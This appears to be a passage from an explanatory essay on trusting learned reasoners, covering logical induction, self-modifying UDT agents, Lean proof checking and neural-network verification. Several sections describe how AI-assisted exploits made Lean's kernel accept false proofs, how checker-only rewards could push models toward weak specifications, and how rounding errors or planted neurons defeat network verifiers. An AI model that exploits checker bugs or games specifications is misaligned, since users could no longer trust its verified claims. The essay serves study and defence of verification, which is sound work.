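In the long run, then, today's price already equals the price expected later. A reasoner can meet this condition and still seriously distrust its later probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a reasoner who thinks φ is 50% likely and expects to learn whether φ is true, but then to give it probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The expected later probability is still 50%, as required.

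The self-trust theorem excludes this case. Roughly, it says that if the inductor learned that its later probability for φ would exceed p, its present probability for φ would be at least about p:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

This version is too strong, because φ might be equivalent to "my later probability for φ is below p". Learning that the later probability exceeds p then shows that φ is false. The exact theorem therefore uses a gradual test, Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > p), whose value changes continuously from 0 to 1 across an interval of width δ. If 1(φₙ) is 1 when φₙ is true and 0 when it is false, then:

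Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)) ≳ p · Eₙ(Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > p))

The sign ≳ means that the left side can fall below the right only by an amount that shrinks to zero. This small loss of precision prevents the contradiction, as the open intervals do in Christiano's scheme.

This formula alone would not reassure a user, because it describes the inductor's expectations about its later prices, and an overconfident reasoner could have the same expectations. The reason to trust the later prices is the proof that no efficient trader can exploit the market. That proof comes from outside the system, like the consistency proof for Willard's theories.

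### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees concern the limit, so they imply nothing about the prices on any particular day. *Logical Induction* proves that the market would still be a logical inductor if someone changed all the prices on finitely many days, even if they set every price to 0 for the first billion days. Its inventors call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is extremely slow, the known bounds on how fast its prices improve are poor, and it has no method for choosing which questions to use its computing time on.

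The inductor also depends on the theory that supplies its theorems. If PA were inconsistent, its list of theorems would eventually contain a contradiction, and from that day no assignment of truth values would agree with the list. No trader could then count as exploiting the market, so any computable prices would satisfy the criterion. The theorem about confidence in PA's consistency therefore assumes that PA is consistent, and the inductor's confidence gives no independent evidence to someone who doubts PA.

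No result shows that a trained neural network meets the criterion, and a network whose probabilities never change cannot be a logical inductor over PA. The limiting prices of such an inductor are 1 for the theorems of PA and below 1 for every other sentence. If the prices never changed, one could decide whether PA proves a sentence by checking whether its price is 1, but no program can decide this. The argument does not apply to a network that continues training or that reasons for longer each day. But testing could not establish that such a network meets the criterion, because any finite record of prices could come from either a logical inductor or a market that traders can exploit.

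### Agents that maximise expected utility

Christiano's function P illustrates Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose P(S) = 0.3. P then gives probability 1 to "P('S') < 0.4", and so also to "if P('S') is at least 0.95, then S", because the first statement rules out the "if" part of the second. A version of Löb's theorem for high probabilities would imply that P(S) = 1, but P(S) is 0.3.

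This removes the Löbian obstacle but does not show that an agent will trust its successors, and Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong did not prove that it will. Their paper gives positive results for agents that maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

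Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that maximises its expected gain after seeing heads will refuse to pay. But before the flip, committing to pay is worth $45 on average, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself in advance. An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) pays without rewriting itself.

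The simplest theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a complete policy, meaning a response to every possible observation. The theorem assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification is never strictly better. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision at once and never has to trust a later one.

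UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which is more realistic but can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. Each time, it knows whether this is the first or second attempt. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If the agent expects to press red on the other attempt, it will press red on this one too. It would then benefit from turning itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, which chooses all its responses together. One theorem avoids the problem by assuming that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good. By the paper's own account, this comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

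Their main theorem uses five narrower assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further self-modifications.
- A self-modification has the same expected utility as pretending to make it when the agent would have given the new response anyway.
- The agent expects that leaving the other response to its own calculation of the best pair of actions will do at least as well as fixing that pair now.
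- The agent is certain that the best response to the other observation is the same whether it chooses that response separately or as part of the best pair.
- The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know which actions it will take.

These assumptions imply that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Forcing a particular later response can do no better than the best pair of actions, and, by the last three assumptions, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the later choice open.

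The conclusion allows ties, so an agent might still modify itself when it expects no gain or loss. It also applies whatever the agent's utility function is, so an agent with harmful goals would have no motive to change them. The third assumption is particularly demanding, because the agent must know how good its later choice will be, or overestimate it, without knowing what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also relies on probabilities assigned to statements about those same probabilities. Christiano's framework could supply these, but not in a form that a program can compute.

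Demski and colleagues call their theorems sketches and propose using logical induction to make them more realistic. But a logical inductor's early prices can be almost arbitrary, and a UDT agent that judged every action by those prices would inherit their errors. The inductor also prices only finitely many sentences on any day, so it has no price for a sentence that lists all of that day's prices, which is longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modification that extends the inductor's beliefs to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this modification, together with further conditions on the agent's beliefs, will make a tiling theorem possible for agents with limited computing time.

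## Checking a learned system's proofs one at a time

A logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the long run, but the user of a learned system usually wants to know whether one particular answer is right. If the answer is a mathematical claim, the user can require a formal proof and have a separate program check every step. The check is mechanical, so the user doesn't need to know how the system found the proof. The system doesn't need to be consistent either, since a model that contradicts itself in conversation can still write a valid proof.

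In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models, and that it doesn't matter if they hallucinate, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann also described the checker as a small amount of code that is itself verified. That was not yet true of Lean, the software behind most recent AI proofs, and in 2026 several people used AI to find ways to make Lean accept false proofs.

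### Statement, proof, kernel and axioms

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. This is a complete, if tiny, example:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b

#print axioms add_swap
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. Someone has to write this statement, and the model then supplies the proof after `:=`. Here the proof just cites a theorem from Lean's library.

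Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof as an expression of that type. The kernel, a small trusted core, works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement. If the model had written `Nat.mul_comm a b`, Lean would have rejected the proof, because that expression proves a × b = b × a.

Longer proofs usually consist of commands, called tactics, that make Lean construct the expression. An example on Lean's home page proves (x − 1)(1 + x + ... + xⁿ⁻¹) = xⁿ − 1 in one line, using induction and an automatic search called `grind`. The kernel checks whatever `grind` finds, so a bug in `grind` cannot produce a false theorem if the kernel is correct. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) argue that this division between untrusted proofs and a trusted kernel suits AI-assisted mathematics well.

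The last line of the example lists the axioms that the proof uses. The list matters because a file can declare new axioms, including one that states the desired theorem. A model can also write the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Lean then gives a warning but accepts the theorem, and `sorryAx` appears in the list. Most of Lean's mathematics relies on three standard axioms: equivalent statements are equal, related objects can be merged into one, and an element can be chosen from anything nonempty.

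### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Nobody could have read the whole proof, yet the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it the next day. Their joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in English, gives four reasons.

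The formal statement was correct. Mathlib already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the year before. The hypothesis is about a function ζ of complex numbers. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

If ζ(s) = 0, s is none of −2, −4, −6, ..., and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The usual ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so the definition explicitly excludes 1. Experts had checked these details before anyone had a proof.

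The code also compiled, and dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland kept a public log of such checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the five main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

The communities then had to confirm that the code proved Mathlib's statement and not a different one with the same name. Someone wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Two independent tools compared this file with Alpöge's, and the statements matched. Sutherland also compared the copy of Mathlib with the official one, byte for byte.

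Several kernels accepted the proof. They read an exported data file of about 62 gigabytes, so no code hidden in the sources could interfere. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer checker, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in just over three minutes. The older copy of con-leche shipped with Lean had returned no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the proof.

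Alpöge's release also included a proof of the corresponding hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to ζ. A 76,000-line version of the proof followed on 25 November. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported that both versions passed computer checks.

### Proving the wrong thing

The Riemann hypothesis had a formal statement that people unconnected with the proof had written and reviewed. Most claims don't. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Suppose a user asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is in increasing order:

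```
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

This program ignores its input and returns an empty list. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, since an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The user should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. If the model writes the specification as well as the proof, an error like this can easily go unnoticed, and training that rewards a model only for passing the checker could encourage such errors.

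A valid formal proof can also differ from the argument it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The Lean check therefore supports the result but does not verify the argument in the paper.

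Programs are harder to specify than mathematical conjectures. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Anthropic's announcement, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), contrasts this with seL4, an operating-system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years of expert work. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error. It covers only single-threaded programs and inputs up to a set size, so a user with several threads or a larger input would need another proof. It also does not establish whether the library computes the right answers.

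Even a strong specification can miss something important. The main theorem about one compression library written in Lean is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. A Claude agent then ran more than 105 million tests on the library and found two bugs, neither of which contradicted the theorem. One could make the library stop responding, and was in a part that had no specification. The other was a memory error in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, argues more generally that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

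Translation can also introduce errors when the original program is not in Lean. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used existing tools to translate cryptographic code from Rust into Lean and had AI provers prove it correct. They conclude that AI output cannot compromise soundness, because the Lean kernel checks every proof. This is a good reason not to worry about the provers, but the kernel doesn't check that the translation behaves like the Rust program, so users still have to trust the translation tools.

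### Bugs in the checker

These errors all leave the kernel working as intended. A soundness bug is more serious, because it lets the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026, most of them found with AI.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running hostile code in the same process as the kernel, so checking an exported proof separately was still safe. The next bug did not have this limitation. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The file contained no `sorry`, and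 the kernel accepted it.

According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel dropped one argument without checking it when it processed a certain kind of nested definition, so a proof could hide an ill-formed expression there. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which did check that argument but had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the official kernel's bug was exploitable even when users followed the recommended procedure for untrusted proofs.

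In September the developers fixed three more ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that nanoda also accepted one of the resulting proofs. Another used a flaw in the runtime, so a review of the kernel's logic would not have found it. The runtime counts how many references to each object are in use, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could make this 32-bit counter overflow. The runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use the resulting corruption to prove False.

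All three exploits needed deliberately constructed input, so ordinary users were unlikely to trigger them by accident. It is less clear how likely a learned system is to look for such bugs when it can't find a real proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. The known cases therefore show that models can exploit such bugs, but not that they do so unprompted. Lean's official guide still recommends treating unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious, which seems sensible given how little effort the extra checks take.

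Using several kernels reduces the risk. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that having one computer check another's work need not be circular, because different kernels are unlikely to share a bug. That is usually right, but the Collatz file got past two kernels through a different bug in each. Kernels are also not independent when one copies another's design. Lean4lean, a checker written in Lean by Mario Carneiro, reproduces the official kernel's treatment of these definitions, so it had the same Collatz bug.

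### Verifying the checker, and where Gödel's theorem enters

A more thorough remedy is to prove the checker correct. There are two different claims one might try to prove about a checker for a logic L:

- Every proof the checker accepts follows the rules of L.
- The checker never accepts a proof of 0 = 1.

The first claim is about whether a program implements a definition correctly, and a theory much weaker than L may be enough to prove it. If the checker accepts every correct proof, the second claim implies that L is consistent. If L also contains enough arithmetic, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, proving the second claim requires assumptions beyond L.

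John Harrison created the proof assistant HOL Light, whose kernel is only about 400 lines long. In *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006), he used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. He proved in HOL Light's full logic that the logic without its axiom of infinity is consistent. After adding an axiom that provides a larger universe of sets, he also proved that the full logic is consistent. Neither result conflicts with Gödel's theorem, because each proof uses a stronger logic than the one it proves consistent.

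These proofs wouldn't persuade anyone who doubts HOL Light's logic, but few users do. Users worry more that a programmer has written a rule incorrectly, for instance by mishandling variables with the same name. Such a mistake would probably have blocked Harrison's proof.

Harrison's model left out the kernel's mechanisms for introducing definitions, and he did not verify the program that actually runs. Candle, a later, verified version of HOL Light, closed both gaps. In *Candle* (2022), Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues proved that every theorem exported by the program's machine code is valid in higher-order logic. Their proof covers the compiler, so users no longer have to trust it. Users still have to trust the processor and HOL4, the proof assistant the researchers used.

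Lean gained a verified checker during the search for kernel bugs. Joachim Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, supervised Claude as it wrote the checker, con-leche, and proved it correct. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the theorem is that every collection of definitions and proofs con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker. Con-leche also executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when it checks Mathlib.

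The compiler and runtime could still introduce errors. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust as con-ron, then proved with a verification tool that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. A proof that passes both checkers could exploit a runtime bug only if Rust and Lean shared that bug. Carneiro has also been working for several years on a correctness proof for lean4lean. In October de Moura expected that proof within months, and in December Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI had finished the unpublished part.

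Con-leche's proof is written in Lean, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so relying on that check is somewhat circular. But a kernel bug would undermine the result only if it affected this particular proof and hid a real mistake in con-leche, and the known bugs required carefully constructed input. Other kernels can check the proof too.

Gödel's theorem constrains what the proof must assume, which for con-leche is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. The model comes from Carneiro's thesis *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), which uses ZFC together with inaccessible cardinals, infinite sets so large that each one provides a model of ZFC. Paulson (2021) points out in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* that, by Gödel's theorem, the usual axioms of set theory cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

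The joint statement on the Riemann hypothesis includes this condition, describing the proofs about con-leche and con-ron as "relative to set theory". Mint's report leaves the condition out, which makes the guarantee sound absolute.

Paulson gave the first machine-checked proof of Gödel's second theorem, using the proof assistant Isabelle. His proofs of both incompleteness theorems took fewer than 12,400 lines. He notes that people often take the first theorem to mean that mathematics cannot be formalised, although his own paper is one of many examples of formalised mathematics. It would be a similar mistake to infer from the second theorem that nobody can verify a proof checker. Most of the bugs found in 2026 were programming errors, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

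For the Riemann hypothesis, consistency is also all one needs from the logic, because a consistent theory with enough arithmetic never proves a false universal statement. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a universal statement about whole numbers. For every n ≥ 1,

σ(n) ≤ Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) ln Hₙ

where σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n and Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n. If the hypothesis were false, a finite calculation would reveal some n that violates this inequality. Lean's logic could carry out the calculation and would then contradict Alpöge's theorem. So if the kernels did their job and Lean's logic is consistent, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

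### Models trained to convince a verifier

Many useful answers are not theorems that anyone would want to write in Lean. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum train a model to answer a question and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. The program may send the model several questions, chosen partly at random, as in the interactive proofs that cryptographers have studied since the 1980s.

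The simplest example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and gives the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier can confirm the answer without computing the greatest common divisor itself. It checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none is larger than 6.

The guarantee has two parts. The first, soundness, is that for every input, whatever a model sends, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability. The second is that when inputs come from a particular distribution, the trained model usually gives a right answer that the verifier accepts. Only the second part depends on training, so a badly trained model will have more answers rejected, but the limit on the probability of accepting a wrong answer stays the same.

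Amit and her co-authors describe two ways of training such a model. It can imitate recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted, or it can generate its own conversations with the verifier and learn from the ones that succeed.

If a model is right 99% of the time on a test, a user still can't tell whether a particular answer is one of its mistakes. With a sound verifier, the user can check that answer. If the check fails, the user learns little, because the answer may be right even if the model failed to prove it. The method also works only for questions that have a sound verifier, and nobody has designed one to judge whether a legal argument is persuasive or a business plan is wise.

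A proof can also establish where an answer came from. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that cryptographically proves that a particular language model generated a particular reply. Anyone can check the proof for a 1,024-token request in about 20 seconds, but generating replies with proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as ordinary use. The researchers proved in Lean that the protocol is sound, but they don't guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. The reply may still be false, since the model can make mistakes.

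If Lean's logic is consistent and the checker works, a user who accepts only claims with checked Lean proofs will have a consistent set of claims, even if the model's output in conversation contradicts them. The user has to check each new proof, because earlier valid proofs do not guarantee that the next one is valid. The checker also does not verify what the model writes around the proof, such as an English summary or a claim about what the theorem implies. The Lean and Mathlib communities hope that mathematicians will now explain the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. Mathematicians who ask Claude for help with this will have to judge its explanations themselves.

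## Proving properties of the network itself

A proof checker can only check answers that come with a formal proof, and most of a learned system's answers don't. One alternative is to prove something about the network itself. Once training has stopped, a network is a fixed formula with known numbers in it, so people can reason about it from outside, as they would about any other formula. Network verification means proving that a given network has a stated property on every input in a stated set.

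### Why the obstacle is cost

Gödel's theorem and Rice's theorem do not rule out proofs about a network's behaviour on inputs of bounded size, because a computer can represent only finitely many such inputs and a program can in principle check them all. In practice, there are far too many to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may change by at most 1, there can be 3^3072 images to check, a number with 1,466 digits.

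Verifiers therefore treat the inputs as real numbers and reason about whole regions at once. Many of the networks they handle use the function relu(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Each neuron, a unit that computes this function, is either on (returning z) or off (returning 0). Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and linear functions are easy to check. But a network with 300 of these neurons has up to 2^300 patterns of on and off.

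Nobody knows a method that always avoids this explosion. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, recall the proof that verifying relu networks is NP-complete. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a given logical formula. All known methods for solving 3-SAT can take exponentially long. The field's annual competition includes networks that encode such formulas (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Each input stands for a variable. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula, and the second is positive if any input is not 0 or 1. Proving that the first output never reaches 1 while the second is 0 amounts to proving that the formula has no solution.

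### Bounds and case splits

The function f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) is a network with one input and two neurons. Suppose we want to prove that f(x) is never negative when x is between −1 and 1. The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, passes a range of values through each step:

1. x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, so relu(x + 1) does too.
2. x lies between −1 and 1, so relu(x) lies between 0 and 1.
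3. The difference lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2.

The lower bound is −1, so the proof fails. These bounds are correct but loose. For f(x) to equal −1, relu(x + 1) would have to be 0, which requires x = −1, and relu(x) would have to be 1, which requires x = 1. The intervals don't record that both neurons receive the same x.

Splitting the range at x = 0 settles which neurons are on, so we can use exact linear formulas:

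- If x is between −1 and 0, then relu(x + 1) = x + 1 and relu(x) = 0. So f(x) = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x is between 0 and 1, then f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1.

Together these give a range from 0 to 1, which proves the property. Using interval arithmetic on the two halves would also have proved it, but with a range from 0 to 2, because interval arithmetic cannot cancel the two x's in the second case.

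Splitting every neuron takes too long in a large network, so the leading verifiers first try to avoid splitting. The CROWN method replaces each undecided neuron with one straight line above it and one below. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. So f(x) is at least (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2, which is never negative on this interval, so the proof needs no split. The upper bound on f(x) uses a line below relu(x), which can be λx for any λ between 0 and 1. Choosing λ = 0 gives f(x) ≤ x + 1, so f(x) is at most 2, while λ = 1 gives f(x) ≤ 1. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

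In a deep network, the gaps between each neuron's output and the lines that bound it add up, and the bounds become too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits a neuron into its on and off cases and computes new bounds for each. It keeps splitting neurons until it proves the property, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. This procedure is called branch and bound.

### Consistency between two answers

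Let p(x) be the probability that a network assigns to a sentence x, and let n(x) be the negation of x. Consistency requires, among other things, that p(x) + p(n(x)) = 1 for every x. This property relates the network's outputs on two inputs, whereas most verification concerns its output on one.

To verify it, we can take two copies of the network, feed x to one and n(x) to the other, add the outputs and subtract 1. This gives a larger network, and the verifier has to prove that its output is always within a small tolerance of 0. The method must track how both copies' outputs depend on x. If it only bounds each output separately, between 0.2 and 0.8, it can only prove that the sum lies between 0.4 and 1.6, even if the sum is always exactly 1.

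Researchers already verify properties of this kind. VNN-COMP includes networks that estimate how many results a database query will return, and one requirement is that a larger input must give a larger estimate. The competition's original language for stating properties could not describe several uses of the same network, but Ladner and colleagues report that a version released in 2026 can. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) compares two different networks in the same way, and proves limits on how far a layer of a language model can differ from a simpler network meant to explain it.

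A designer can also build the property in, so that it holds whatever the parameters are. Let h be any network with a single number as output, and suppose that n undoes itself, so that n(n(x)) = x. Define

p(x) = sigmoid(h(x) − h(n(x))), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Replacing x with n(x) swaps the two terms, so p(n(x)) = sigmoid(−(h(x) − h(n(x)))). Since sigmoid(z) + sigmoid(−z) = 1 for every z, p(x) + p(n(x)) = 1. The proof is equally short however large h is, and it still holds after h is retrained.

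This kind of consistency is compatible with any amount of error. If h is constant, p gives every sentence probability 1/2. If h is higher for every false sentence than for its negation, so is p. p can also be inconsistent across three sentences. For example, it can give 0.9 to each of A, A → B and ¬B, although coherent probabilities for them would add up to at most 2.

### Negation in ordinary language

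In a formal language, a program can compute n by counting the negation signs at the start of a sentence. It adds a negation sign if the count is even and removes one if the count is odd, so applying n twice returns the original sentence. But p can still give different probabilities to B and ¬¬B, which mean the same thing, because the construction never compares them.

The problem is much worse in English. The negation of "The shop is open" could be "The shop is not open", "The shop is closed" or "It isn't true that the shop is open". The map n returns only one of these, so p can still contradict itself on the others. The negation of "Everyone left" is "Not everyone left", but a program that put "not" before the verb would produce "Everyone did not leave", which is ambiguous. To cover every case, n would have to work on meanings. Nobody has written exact rules for finding the meaning of an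 English sentence, and if a second network found the meanings instead, its mistakes would become mistakes in the specification.

A VNN-COMP benchmark called safeNLP shows how researchers work around this. In one part, a small network with 128 hidden neurons has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers reworded each question, partly with a language model, and used another network to turn each version into a point in a 30-dimensional space. They then took the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier has to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as such a question. But the proof doesn't establish that the box contains every way of asking the question, or that it contains nothing else.

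Ladner and Althoff build similar regions from dictionary synonyms. They found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next word in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be correct, because a dictionary synonym can alter a sentence's meaning, but a specification that required the same prediction every time would count even those as errors.

### How large the verified networks are

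Thirteen tools competed in VNN-COMP 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance systems with 300 neurons to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The difficulty depends on how much the input may vary as well as on the size of the network. In some VGG-16 questions, only one pixel can change, while in others all 150,528 input values can.

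Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but makes it less accurate. One such classifier was right on 84% of its test images, and α,β-CROWN proved that it was right on 66% of the test images and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2 on a scale of 255. Another network of the same design was right on 57% of images, and the verifier could prove that it was right on 35% and would stay right under changes of up to 8. Across six networks of this kind and 60,000 questions, about 5% of the questions were still unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

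Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one very wide layer, whose parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, and needed almost 27 gigabytes on one graphics processor. Dividing the work between two processors halved this, but this method made the bounds much looser in deeper networks. A second method kept the bounds identical but saved less memory.

Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. The two in the competition's image benchmark have only two and three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. They asked whether small changes to the numbers that represent the input text could change the model's most likely next token (a word or word fragment).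 They certified that this token would stay ahead of the next 19 most likely tokens for 45 of 50 inputs, but that it would stay ahead of every other token in the vocabulary of about 50,000 for only 20 inputs.

These changes were at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. The certificates are also not strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues handled several layers by estimating one source of error from samples and then doubling the estimate for safety. They searched for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none.

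Ladner and Althoff say that verifiers do not yet scale to a complete language model. They analyse one layer at a time and suggest linking the results, which requires every possible output of one layer to fall inside the region verified for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, that region is still about five times too small.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) has the more modest aim of bounding the probability of a harmful reply to one fixed prompt. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to 1, so if a user has found harmless replies with a total probability of 0.9, harmful ones have a total probability of at most 0.1. The method relies on a human moderator or another neural network to decide which replies are harmful.

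### Guarantees that turned out to be wrong

A verifier usually proves properties of the network as a formula over the real numbers, but the computer that runs the network rounds the result of each step, so the outcome can depend on the order of the steps. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Doing the subtraction first, as in 2^24 − 2^24 + 1, gives 1.

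In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to defeat a verifier called MIPVerify. They dimmed an image until the verifier could only just certify that no small change would alter the network's answer. Then they tried tiny random changes within the certified range until rounding errors produced a different answer.

An attacker who also controls the network can do far more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, gave a digit classifier an extra neuron that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on the number format or the order of addition, and can switch the network to wrong answers. One version of the network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one number format and 0.11% in the other. The researchers tested eight verifiers in ten configurations,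 and all ten missed both the switch that depended on the number format and the hardest of three switches that depended on the order of addition.

Verifying the network in exact arithmetic would not help, because the network would still round when people used it. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, ideally a fixed number format and order of operations. Graphics processors often vary the order from run to run. This variation also affects the formula for p, because if a computer gets slightly different values for h(x) when it calculates p(x) and p(n(x)), their sum can differ slightly from 1.

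Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a counterexample they claimed to have. The winner did this once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did it 94 times. The organisers often don't know the right answer in advance, so they may not notice when every tool makes the same mistake. Some benchmarks therefore use questions with known answers, including some with hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program could check.

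### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The methods so far do not use any understanding of how a network solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such understanding makes proofs shorter. They tried to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small one-layer transformers that return the largest of K numbers.

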